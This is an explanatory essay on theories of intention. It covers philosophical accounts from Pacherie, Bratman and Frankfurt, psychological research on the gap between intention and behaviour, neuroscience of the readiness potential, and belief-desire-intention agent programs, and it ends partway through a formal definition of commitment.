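Pacherie (2006) shows why many researchers have kept the two kinds apart. *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions* lists seven functions that philosophers have given to intentions. Three typically operate between the decision and the start of the action: ending deliberation, prompting thought about means, and coordinating the action with other plans and other people. The other four operate from the start of the action to its end: starting the action, keeping it going, guiding it, and monitoring it for errors.

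Pacherie did not think these functions were enough to classify intentions, so she also looked at content and speed. A person can plan a visit to the hairdresser days ahead without knowing which bus they will take. When the time comes, they have to think about a particular bus, stop and door, which Pacherie calls anchoring the plan in the situation. Below that level, she places motor intentions, which control the details of movement faster than conscious thought can, as when a tennis player returning a serve has very little time to decide anything.

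Brozzo objects that how detailed an intention is, and whether it refers to particular things nearby, do not reliably depend on when someone has it. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Wilma is standing at a bus stop when she sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window. She starts running to save him before she has worked out how, so her intention is still vague when she is already acting on it. An intention can also refer to a particular object well before the action, as when someone editing an article intends to drink that cup of tea on her desk when she finishes, which may be hours away.

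In later work with the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, Pacherie herself put less weight on content. She and Haggard argue that prospective and immediate intentions can represent much the same thing and differ mainly in when they occur. Both help turn an abstract representation of a goal into a particular action, but the agent may fill in the details earlier or later. One member of an assembly might decide the night before to sit near the front and raise her right hand as soon as the chair calls for votes in favour, while another might decide all of this in the few seconds before she raises her hand.

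This is closer to Brozzo's position than it sounds. Pacherie and Haggard still describe two types of intention, one of which has to come before the other, whereas Brozzo would describe an early and a late phase of the same intention. If timing really is the only difference, Brozzo's view seems more plausible, since nobody thinks a belief becomes another kind of belief because someone still holds it a day later. But people usually do fill in details, and Brozzo would then also say that there is a new intention, since she distinguishes intentions by what they represent. So when a rough plan is followed by a more exact one, as is usual, both accounts imply an earlier intention and a later one. They disagree about whether these are different kinds of intention, and the goal-representation definition is compatible with either view.

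### What "before" could mean

The definition has to specify what it means for an intention to precede behaviour. Three cases help distinguish the possibilities. A woman at a meeting decides during the debate to support the motion, and raises her hand when the chair calls for a vote. A man sees a friend across the road and waves without planning to. A swimmer decides on Monday to cross the Channel on Tuesday.

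The most obvious meaning of "before" is that the intention exists earlier than the first movement. The voter's intention precedes the movement by several minutes, and the swimmer's by most of a day. The man's intention to wave precedes his wave by a fraction of a second at most. Some philosophers would deny that it comes earlier at all, because they regard an intention as a cause that operates during the action and sustains it.

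It is also not enough for an intention to come before the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to skip breakfast and then does so because he forgets about it. His intention came first and his behaviour matched it, but he did not skip breakfast intentionally. Similarly, if the swimmer's intention had vanished at her first stroke, it would still have existed before she moved, but she would never have reached France.

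"Before" could instead mean that the agent settles on the goal before choosing the means. This order is good evidence of an intention, but it cannot be a requirement. Piaget looked for it when he watched infants pull a rug to get a toy. It fits the swimmer, who is committed to crossing before she decides how to get around an obstacle in the water, and it fits Wilma, who is already running. But the voter has no means to choose if the meeting votes by show of hands. The man who waves does not first decide to greet his friend and then choose to do it by waving. The fussy concertgoer settles on the concert and the carriage together.

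The remaining possibility is that "before" means the intention is a cause of each step that carries it out. The voter's intention causes her to raise her hand and keep it up until someone has counted it. The man's intention causes his wave, even if the intention begins only when his arm starts to move. The swimmer's intention to cross is a cause of every stroke. If she decides halfway to go around an obstacle, that new intention causes the detour but not the strokes before it. This meaning also gives the right answer about the woman who thought of a drink only when she saw the glass, since her intention explains why she filled it but not why she walked to the kitchen.

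Only the causal reading fits all three cases, although Anscombe and McDowell would reject it because they deny that an intention causes the action that carries it out. The causal reading also leaves open how the intention must cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* discusses Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope. This wish unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, but he does not loosen it intentionally.

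If "before" means causally upstream, the definition's third condition adds nothing to the fourth, because a state that produces each step is already upstream of it. A separate requirement about time is needed only to define prior intentions. But taken literally, the fourth condition implies that a man who intends to build a squirrel house and never picks up a hammer has no intention, because his intention produces no behaviour. The condition has to say that the state *would* produce the steps in suitable circumstances. McDowell's description of how a prior intention turns into action suggests what these are: the agent knows that the time has come, she has not forgotten or changed her mind, and nothing prevents her from acting.

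## How an intention causes and controls behaviour

In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the wish unnerves him and makes him loosen his grip. He had the goal beforehand, and it caused the outcome he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson (1973), in *Freedom to Act*, gave the climber only a belief and a want, but the same problem can arise when the climber also has an intention. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the climber could decide to let go and only then lose control of his hands. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, borrow another example, of a man who intends to kneel and propose marriage but feels so weak when he reaches his beloved that he sinks to his knees.

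The causal chain from an intention to its result can also deviate from what the agent intended outside the agent's body. Suppose a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally and wanted the victim dead, but he did not kill him intentionally. Davidson was unsure whether the problem of the pigs could be solved, and he thought the problem of the climber could not be. Keil thinks the pigs are the harder case.

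### Looking for the right kind of cause

One suggestion is that the outcome has to come about in the way the agent planned. The gunman planned to kill his victim with a bullet, and pigs were not part of the plan. Keil objects that hardly anything happens exactly as planned, and that plans leave most details open, much as Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder. The gunman had no thoughts about pigs that events could contradict. This objection seems a little hasty, since he presumably did expect the bullet to hit.

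Di Nucci (2013) gives an example that is harder to answer in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. Ian shoots Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero steers it from halfway. It seems wrong to say that Ian killed her intentionally, even though everything goes to plan. The suggestion helps even less with the climber, because people rarely plan how to open their fingers.

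Myles Brand proposed instead that an intention must cause the movement directly, with no intermediate steps. This excludes the climber's nervousness, but it threatens to exclude every other action too, because intentions work through nerve signals and often through further intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, intermediate steps are a problem only when they are of the wrong kind, and Brand's proposal doesn't identify that kind, although it was meant to.

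Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave it to neurophysiology to explain how an intention must cause behaviour for the behaviour to be intentional. Keil replies that scientists would need to know which cases were deviant before they could look for what those cases have in common, and they might find nothing. Even if they could explain the case of the climber who wants to drop his partner and is so unnerved by the thought that he loosens his grip, they would not have explained the case of the gunman who misses his victim but startles a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death, because the gunman's brain and trigger finger worked perfectly.

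The most promising repair is to consider how the behaviour would have changed in other circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, someone letting go on purpose would have opened his hand differently. If he had noticed a safety latch that made letting go pointless, he might not have bothered. The nervous climber's hands would have slackened in both cases. Keil objects that this goes beyond Davidson's original theory, which used only earlier events and what they caused. He may be right, but the goal-representation definition does not need that restriction. The repair also resembles Ward's condition that a directive state must be able to reach its outcome through different behaviours. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution.

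### Guidance while the behaviour lasts

In *The Problem of Action*, Harry Frankfurt (1978) argued that a movement counts as an action because the person is guiding it as it happens, not because of its causal history.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or turns the wheel. He is still guiding the car because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and able to do so. Guidance therefore requires a readiness to correct errors, even if no errors occur. Some bodily processes, such as the widening of the pupils in dim light, correct themselves without the person's guidance, and Frankfurt did not count these as actions.

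The climber does not act when his hands slacken, because he has no control over them. He cannot tighten them or open them more slowly. Di Nucci concludes that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories of action. If control is necessary, a movement can have exactly the right mental cause and still fail to be an action.

That is a good argument against theories that mention only what happened before the action, but it does not show that intentions have no causal role, and Di Nucci does not claim that it does. Guidance seems to need something like a represented goal. A driver who is ready to correct his course must have some course in mind, or nothing would count as an error. The definition can therefore accommodate Frankfurt's point if its fourth condition also requires the goal representation to keep controlling the behaviour after it has started, as the standard against which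 the agent corrects it. The climber's thought of being rid of his companion never controlled his behaviour in this way, because it affected his hands only by making him nervous.

Explaining action in terms of guidance may seem circular, because guiding something sounds like an action. Di Nucci answers that guidance is a passive form of control, as the coasting car illustrates. A more serious limitation is that guidance often ends before the outcome. A marksman cannot steer a bullet after firing it, but if it hits his victim as planned, he has killed intentionally. Intentional results like this require both guidance of the movement and a rough match between the plan and what follows.

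### Plans and commitment

In 1987, Bratman set out a planning theory that explains what a decision adds to even the strongest desire. Programmers later used the theory as a basis for software.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with a choice between holidays in Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie. Suppose that in March a woman with time for only one holiday slightly prefers Daytona Beach. This is her strongest desire, but she is still comparing the two, so it would be premature to book a hotel. In April she decides on Daytona Beach. She can now stop weighing the options, which she could have done indefinitely, and turn to new questions, such as how long to stay and how to get there. When a cousin invites her to Poughkeepsie for the same week, she may want very much to accept, but she cannot sensibly intend to be in both places, so she declines.

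In May a friend shows her some photographs, and for a few days Poughkeepsie appeals to her more. She does not cancel the hotel or reconsider her plan, though she would if she heard that a hurricane was coming. Her intention persists although a rival desire is now stronger, whereas in March she had the strongest desire but not the intention. If she had found the two places equally attractive from the start, she would have had no strongest desire to follow, and her decision would have settled the matter.

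Philosophers disagree about why a person ought to stick to a decision. If deciding to do something were an extra reason to do it, even a foolish decision would help justify the action. Bratman therefore denies that intentions work by adding reasons. He first argued that people get more of what they want in the long run if their plans are stable and consistent. Critics replied that a habit can be useful in general and still lead someone to act irrationally on a particular occasion. He has since argued that stable plans are also part of governing one's own life. Some philosophers think there are no special requirements on intentions, only reasons for and against the actions themselves.

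Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's intentions must be consistent. Someone might apply for two jobs that start on the same day, hoping to get one and knowing she cannot take both. Bratman would say that she intends to *try* for each job but does not intend to get either. Hugh McCann objects that this posits extra states that look very much like intentions. One could say instead that she intends to get each job, and that good reasons can outweigh the demand for consistency. On that view, intentions normally rule out conflicting plans, but a state that does not could still be an intention.

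### What keeps an intention in place

Bratman's theory explains why stable intentions are useful, but not how the mind keeps them stable. Carruthers offers an explanation involving feeling and attention.

He describes intentions as "cold" states that have no feeling of their own but affect how people feel. For example, a student who intends to study for a test is tempted by a favourite video game. When she notices that playing would interfere with studying, she feels slightly bad about the idea, which discourages her from considering it further. If she likes to think of herself as strong-willed, recalling her intention may also make her want to carry it out.

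Her intention also controls her behaviour in a way that does not depend on feelings. Once active, it directs her attention to things like where she left the textbook, and attending to them suppresses whatever else competes for her attention. Active motor plans likewise suppress rival plans, and the same happens at each more detailed level of movement. So the intention makes her less likely to think of the alternatives or act on them.

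This account fits some facts about self-control. Carruthers cites evidence that self-control improves as the prefrontal cortex matures, and that people control their emotional reactions less well after a sleepless night. He also thinks that much of what we call willpower is skill in changing the situation or redirecting attention. But the explanation works best for intentions that are active. The woman going to Daytona Beach spends most of April thinking about other things, so the suppression of rival motor plans can hardly explain how her intention lasts through that time.

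### From a distant goal to a movement

Pacherie distinguished three levels of intention in 2006. In her updated version, developed with Myrto Mylopoulos, these are distal, proximal and motor intentions, which can all operate at once. One of her examples, slightly expanded, shows how they fit together. A man who is usually late intends to surprise a friend by arriving on time.

His distal intention is the result of deliberation. It draws on what he believes about the journey and has to fit his other plans for the day. What it passes down is a plan in fairly general terms, such as to leave at six and drive. It also continues to control the action once he has set off, by checking whether what he is doing still makes sense in view of his reasons. If he finds that he could be punctual only by speeding through crowded streets, he may decide to leave the surprise for another day. (In 2006 Pacherie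 assigned this kind of control to the middle level.)

The proximal intention fits this general plan to the situation, based on what he can see and what he remembers about his own abilities. If a van is blocking the lane, he goes around it. He makes this correction in light of his immediate goal and the situation as he perceives it, without reconsidering whether to go.

The motor intention receives that immediate goal, along with visual information about the position and shape of the object he is about to handle. It specifies movements in a form his muscles can carry out. Corrections at this level, such as small changes in his grip as the wheel turns, are mostly automatic.

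A person can also leave less for the later stages to do by deciding in advance how she will respond if a particular thing happens. Mylopoulos and Pacherie cite ample evidence that people who make such if-then plans are more likely to achieve their goals. But the expected cue may never appear, or it may trigger the action when something unforeseen has made it a bad idea.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie think the model can explain many deviant cases. The man who sinks to his knees intended to kneel, but his intention did not produce a motor intention, so the chain lacked a link. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Keil mentions Alfred Mele's version of the climber story, in which the signals to let go do reach the climber's muscles. His fingers begin to move, the feeling unnerves him, and only then does his grip give way. Here the motor intention was present but did not stay in control, so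 the model needs Frankfurt's point as well as the extra level.

### Directing an action without being an intention

Evidence that the brain represents actions in advance goes back at least to 1917. In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo describes Karl Lashley's study of a man who had lost all feeling in one leg. Even blindfolded, the man could bend his knee to an angle Lashley asked for. He could neither see nor feel the leg, so he could not have been adjusting the movement as he made it. Skilled musicians can also move their fingers at up to 16 strokes a second, which is too fast for the sensation of one stroke to guide the next.

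These cases could involve only stored instructions to the muscles, but Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that some motor representations are about outcomes. They cite experiments that kept the outcome the same while changing the movements. For example, ordinary pliers grip when the hand closes, and reverse pliers grip when it opens. Some signs of motor processing matched the grasping, whichever way the hand moved. Other experiments kept the grasping movement the same and varied what came next, such as eating the object or putting it down. Again, some of the activity depended on the outcome.

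Motor processes carry information about outcomes, but that alone does not mean they represent them. Butterfill and Sinigaglia then argue that this information helps to plan and control movement. The best way to pick up a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is about to carry it or empty it, so planning the grip is easier with a representation of what comes next. Because the human hand can move in more than twenty independent ways, representing outcomes also makes it simpler to predict the effects of a movement and correct the movement.

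Butterfill and Sinigaglia do not count motor representations as intentions, even if these representations represent outcomes and help to bring them about, because they think the two have different formats. A line on a map and a set of written directions can describe the same route, but reversing the route is easier with the map, and listing the landmarks may be easier with the directions. They look for similar clues about format in how people imagine actions. The time it takes to imagine moving an object is closely related to the time it takes to move it. Turning a cup's handle to an awkward angle makes the cup harder to grasp, and also makes grasping it harder to imagine. They infer that this kind of imagining shares a distinctively motor format with action. Unlike motor representations, intentions can be premises or conclusions when someone reasons about what to do, because they have the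 format of thoughts.

Differences in performance are only indirect evidence that intentions and motor representations differ in format. If they do differ, a theory must also explain how they avoid conflict, such as a cook intending to empty a pan while her motor system prepares to carry it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that an intention can refer to an outcome by deferring to a motor representation of it, roughly as a person can mean "do it like that" without being able to describe the movement.

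Brozzo also denies that all of Pacherie's motor intentions are real intentions. She argues that real intentions must be open to reason, which requires that the agent can become conscious of what they represent. Mylopoulos and Pacherie concede that their usage departs from tradition, but reply that higher-level intentions keep motor intentions consistent with the agent's other plans. This consistency explains why the system works, but it does not make each part open to reason.

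The dispute exposes a problem with defining an intention as a goal representation. A motor representation of grasping stands for an outcome, exists before the hand moves and produces the movement. It meets all four conditions of the definition, even if guiding the movement is also required, so anyone who thinks it is not an intention has to add another condition.

### Two lists of functions

The demanding view adds Bratman's functions to those that operate during the action. On this view, a state is an intention only if it does all of the following:

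- represents an outcome or action as something to bring about
- ends deliberation about whether to pursue it
- prompts reasoning about the means
- rules out conflicting plans, at least normally
- resists reconsideration until there is good reason for it
- starts the behaviour when the time comes
- sustains and guides the behaviour, correcting errors until it is complete

The minimal view keeps roughly what Butterfill and Sinigaglia find that intentions and motor representations have in common, although they would not call everything that meets it an intention:

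- represents an outcome to bring about
- causes behaviour, in a way that would normally lead to that outcome
- guides the behaviour while it lasts

The woman's plan to go to Daytona Beach satisfies both lists, but the motor representation that directs her hand to her suitcase satisfies only the second.

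## Measuring human intentions before people act

The woman who has decided on Daytona Beach could tell a researcher in April that she intends to go there. Most psychologists who study intentions rely on reports like hers and then check what people do. Some neuroscientists instead look for brain activity that comes before a movement, since people might have an intention before they are aware of it.

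### What people say they intend

The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s, treats intention as the immediate cause of behaviour. In this theory, a woman's intention to exercise depends on whether she thinks exercising is good, whether she thinks other people want her to do it, and how much control she thinks she has over it.

Researchers usually measure a person's intention with a questionnaire. They might ask her how strongly she agrees, on a scale from one to seven, that she intends to exercise three times next week. Afterwards they ask how often she exercised, or check her gym's records.

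Studies word their questions about intention differently. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, distinguish between asking people what they intend to do, what they want to do, and how likely they think they are to do it. People who estimate how likely they are to exercise are making a forecast, and they can allow for the chance that laziness will stop them. In a 1988 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), such forecasts had an average correlation of 0.57 with behaviour, compared with 0.49 for stated intentions. The question that best predicts behaviour is therefore not necessarily the best measure of intention.

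Even a question that uses the word "intend" can be ambiguous. In *Reviving the conceptual intricacies of the intention construct in health research*, Rhodes and Rebar (2017) point out that "intention" can mean a decision, which a person either has or hasn't made, or the strength of a commitment, which comes in degrees. Suppose two people both circle five out of seven in answer to such a question. One has decided to go running but doesn't care much about it, while the other is keen but still making up his mind. On Bratman's view, only the person who has decided has an intention. Rhodes and Rebar recommend calling the decision "decisional intention" and the degree of commitment "intention strength".

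### How often people do what they intend

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour across 422 studies. Squaring this correlation shows that intentions account for 28% of the variance in behaviour. Predicting each person's behaviour from their stated intention with a straight-line formula would therefore give an average squared error 28% smaller than predicting the same average behaviour for everyone.

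How well intentions predict behaviour depends partly on who reports the behaviour. Armitage and Conner found that the theory of planned behaviour explained 31% of the variance in behaviour when participants described their own, but only 21% when researchers observed it or used other objective measures. Prediction also varies with the type of behaviour. For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reported a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, or about 17% of the variance.

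Researchers can also calculate what share of the people who intended to do something didn't do it, a method described in *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025). For exercise, the share was 46% in one analysis and 48% in a later update with data on almost 30,000 people. Only about 4% of participants in the update exercised without having intended to, so people who exercise have usually intended to. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time.

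Intentions can fail this often and still be states that would produce behaviour in suitable circumstances, because circumstances are often unsuitable. Some people forget. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Other people change their minds at the last moment and no longer have the intention.

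Some people remember their intention and still want to act, but find it too difficult. McIntosh, Griffiths and colleagues (2026), in *From intention–behavior gap to dietary affordances*, define an intention as "a mental representation of a planned future action or outcome", which is close to the goal-representation definition. They argue that people who intend to eat sustainably often fail because of prices, lack of time and unreliable supplies rather than a lack of motivation. In an analysis of 39 tests covering ten health behaviours, Hagger and Hamilton's *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* (2025) reports that intentions predicted behaviour better among people who felt they had more control over it.

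A real counterexample to the definition would be someone who still had the intention, knew the time had come and was able to act, but did not. A man who lies on the sofa all evening, still meaning to go for a run, comes close. The estimate of one half does not measure how many people are like him.

The best sign that someone will act on an intention is that it has stayed the same over time. Sheeran and Webb found that this stability predicts action better than how certain people say they are. This fits Bratman's claim that intentions are useful because they are stable, but many of the states that questionnaires measure are unstable. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which about half the variance in intentions to be physically active came from individuals' intentions changing over time. If researchers ask in January whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months,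 the intention they measure may be gone by March. Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and then recording who turns up.

### Changing an intention to see what happens

A correlation does not show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone may both intend to run and actually run because she enjoys it, in which case her intention might have no effect on whether she runs. The obvious test is to change some people's intentions and see whether they behave differently.

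Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. The treatments changed intentions (d = 0.66) more than behaviour (d = 0.36), where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the behaviour than about 64% of the control group.

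This is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but not conclusive. A talk that strengthens someone's intention to exercise might also make her more confident or tell her where the nearest pool is, and either could change her behaviour directly. The effect may also be smaller for some behaviours. McDermott (2016) contrasts Webb and Sheeran's result with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, who found weaker effects on physical activity.

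### If-then plans

People can also become more likely to act on an intention without holding it more strongly. One way is to make an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. Someone who intends to take her medicine every day might add the plan, "If I have just brushed my teeth, then I will take my pill."

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of such plans, with more than 8,000 participants. The average effect on goal achievement was d = 0.65, compared with having the intention alone. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form and when people rehearsed them.

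Plans made in advance do not always work. Sas, Hamilton and Hagger (2022), in *The Best Laid Plans*, had 142 students press a key whenever a number appeared on a screen, but not when a letter did. Some of them first made a plan to respond especially fast to the number 5, recited it ten times and had the experimenter test them on it. The others only wrote the number down five times. The plan made no detectable difference to reaction times.

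Sheeran and Webb think if-then plans work, when they do, because people notice the situation more readily and have already linked it to a response. The woman puts down her toothbrush and reaches for the pills without thinking about her health. This resembles a habit, but she set it up by deciding to, not by repeating the action many times. Plans also have larger effects on people who are highly motivated to reach the goal. That suggests the goal still has some influence, although motivated people may just make their plans more carefully.

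### Timing a decision to move

In the 1960s, neuroscientists found that a slow change in voltage on the scalp precedes movements that people make without an external signal. This change, called the readiness potential, comes partly from the supplementary motor area (SMA) and the neighbouring pre-SMA, two regions near the top of the brain.

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues tested whether the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity before a voluntary movement, begins before people are aware of intending to move. Participants watched a clock that went round once every 2.56 seconds and moved a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it (Waller, 2021, *Weighing in on decisions in the brain*). After each movement, they reported the clock's position when they first became aware of intending to move. Electrodes recorded brain activity and the start of the muscle movement. When participants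 had not planned the movement in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before they moved. On average, they reported becoming aware of the intention about 200 milliseconds before they moved.

Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary actions unconsciously, which many people have taken as evidence against free will. His experiment may not show that the intention was unconscious, because participants had already agreed to move and so had a conscious prior intention well before the readiness potential began. *The performance of mind* (2026) makes this point and adds that participants were late to notice only the exact timing of the movement. Libet also asked about an urge, desire or intention without distinguishing them, although a person can feel an urge to scratch an itch and decide not to.

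Recordings from inside the brain have confirmed that activity changes before people report an intention. Waller describes a 2011 study in which Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Some neurons, mostly in the SMA and pre-SMA, gradually changed their firing rate up to 1.5 seconds before the reported intention. The researchers could use the activity of 256 SMA neurons to predict the time of the reported intention with 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds in advance.

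### Reading a choice, and producing the wish to move

In Libet's experiment, people chose only when to move. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues (2007) tried to find out *what* people had decided to do. Participants lay in a scanner and secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. Several seconds later, the numbers appeared, followed by a set of possible answers. The answer each participant picked showed whether they had added or subtracted. Using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay, a classifier predicted the choice with up to 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

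These participants did have prior intentions, since they had made a decision and had to remember it. They didn't know where on the screen the right answer would be, so the classifier could not have been detecting preparation for a particular button press. But like a probe on an artificial network, the classifier shows only that the activity contains information about the choice, not that the brain uses that information to do the calculation.

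In 2008, Chun Siong Soon, Haynes and colleagues looked for brain signals that preceded a decision. Their participants pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, and noted which letter was on a screen when they decided. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted their choice about seven seconds before they reported making it, or perhaps ten seconds allowing for the delay in the scanner's signal.

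However, the accuracy was only about 60%. If someone has no reason to prefer either button, a slight leaning toward the left button could easily make her a little more likely to choose it several seconds later. This would not mean she had already decided, because a leaning, unlike a decision, does not end deliberation.

Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) directly stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients said they wanted to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With stronger stimulation, some thought they had moved, although their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved but denied that they had moved.

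Stimulating the brain is the human counterpart of steering a network, and it gives stronger evidence of causation than decoding does. The parietal stimulation caused a feeling of wanting to move, but it did not make anyone move. The results suggest that the feeling and the movement depend on partly different brain regions. They also make it risky to assume that an intention begins when someone reports it.

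### A random fluctuation that looks like preparation

For decades, most researchers assumed that the readiness potential reflected the brain preparing a movement. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012), Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that much of this signal might come from how researchers average their recordings.

In their model, activity in the motor system rises and falls at random, and a person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. If x is the current level of activity, a standard way to write its change over a short time Δt is

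Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back down, ξ is a new random number at each step, and c sets the size of the random part. Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without randomness, x would level off at I/k = 0.2 and the person would never move. The randomness makes x fluctuate around 0.2 until it happens to reach 0.3.

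To see the readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. In the model, each recording ends with x reaching the threshold, so x has usually been rising just before. The average therefore shows a gradual build-up, even though no decision or other special event happened when the build-up seemed to begin. Similarly, averaging a river's water level over the days before each of its floods would show a steady rise.

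Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit how long participants waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely matched the shape of the early readiness potential (r² = 0.96). If activity is always fluctuating, people should also respond faster when it happens to be near the threshold. To test this, the researchers sometimes interrupted participants with a click and asked them to press a button as fast as possible. The fastest responses followed a more negative voltage, which had begun before the click. Since participants could not predict the click, they could not have been preparing to respond to it.

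On this account, the brain commits to moving now only when activity crosses the threshold. Schurger and colleagues place this about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when their participants reported an urge to move. So there may be no long delay between an unconscious decision and awareness of it.

Other researchers have questioned whether randomness explains everything. Waller cites a 2018 study in which Khalighinejad and colleagues found that brain activity becomes less variable before people start a movement themselves, but not before they respond to a signal. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) acknowledge that a different model, in which activity rises in a straight line at a random speed, can also reproduce the readiness potential and the waiting times.

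Gavenas and colleagues also tested whether the early readiness potential reflects a conscious intention. They asked participants to press the space bar whenever they liked but to stop if they heard a tone. After the tone, participants said whether they had been preparing to move. Previous researchers had found a readiness potential before the tone only when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues found no such difference when they excluded trials in which participants had been too close to moving to stop. When they grouped those trials with the "yes" answers, the difference reappeared. This convincingly explains the earlier result, although the analysis included only 20 people.

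Two other recent studies suggest that the signal does carry information about the coming action. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) varied how well 36 people could predict the sensory effects of pressing a button, and found that the readiness potential "reflects detailed prediction of action outcome". *Effects of Incremental Mechanical Load on Readiness Potential Amplitude During Voluntary Movement* (2026) reports that the signal was larger when 28 people bent an elbow to move a heavier load.

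Random fluctuation alone would not obviously produce these results, but they do not refute the accumulator model, because the load might affect the steady push I. The results also do not show that the signal represents a goal, since people also expect effects they are not trying to bring about.

### Checking a brain signal against what intentions do

Waller asks whether activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA) and pre-SMA does what philosophers say intentions do, from settling on a plan to guiding the movement. She finds that this activity matches the planning functions better than the control of movement.

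The supplementary motor area (SMA) seems to help people hold back from actions that conflict with the one they have settled on. One patient with damage to the SMA on both sides of the brain tended to pick up and use objects at inappropriate times. It is less clear that SMA activity before an action represents a particular plan. A readiness potential also appears before mental arithmetic, so it may reflect a more general kind of preparation. It can also appear when people are unaware of any intention to act. In a 2015 study by Schlegel and colleagues, people squeezed a ball under hypnotic suggestion without this awareness, and their readiness potentials did not differ significantly from those of people who squeezed it normally.

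The evidence on guidance is weaker still. Waller describes an experiment in which researchers temporarily shut down the SMA in monkeys. The monkeys stopped reaching for things on their own initiative, but could still reach successfully when the researchers started the trial. When the primary motor cortex was shut down instead, the monkeys still began to reach but had trouble grasping. This suggests that the SMA helps to start an action and that other regions control it once it is under way. Waller concludes that no small region performs all the functions of an intention, and that the state is probably spread across a network that includes the prefrontal and motor cortex. This is compatible with the goal-representation definition, which does not require the representation to be in one place.

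She also suggests a direct test of whether the SMA guides movement. A person reaches for an object, the object moves after the reach has begun, and researchers briefly disrupt the SMA with a magnetic pulse. If the person can no longer correct the reach, the SMA probably helps to guide it. If the person still reaches the object, SMA activity may not be needed for guidance, even if it accurately predicted when the reach would start.

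## Programs that store their goals explicitly

Some computer programs store their chosen goal in its own place in memory, where an engineer can look it up. Psychologists and neuroscientists, by contrast, have to infer people's intentions from what they say and do, or from brain activity. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program has separate stores for information about the world, outcomes it could pursue, and the goals or plans it has chosen. Programmers call these beliefs, desires and intentions. The idea of treating intentions separately from beliefs and desires comes from Bratman's planning theory.

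### Why a program might need to store a decision

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives the example of software that decides the order in which aircraft land. With information about the planes and the wind, and a way of ranking possible orders, the software can calculate the best one. But the wind may change during the calculation, or while the pilots are following that order.

Under classical decision theory, the program would recalculate after every change, which takes time, and the situation might change again before it finished. An ordinary program would carry out its first answer to the end, even if the planes could no longer land in that order. Rao and Georgeff instead have the program store its chosen course of action and reconsider it only after significant changes. This argument for commitment does not rely on willpower or self-government, but it applies only when the world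 changes about as fast as the program can calculate. A program with unlimited speed could recalculate at every moment instead of committing to a course of action.

### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their basic notion is the persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, an agent x has a persistent goal that p if and only if

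(BEL x ¬p) ∧ (CHOOSE x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEFORE [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p)] ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p))).

The first part means that x believes p is not yet true. The second means that x has chosen the goal that p will become true later. The third adds commitment by requiring that, before x gives up this goal, x come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true (□¬p).

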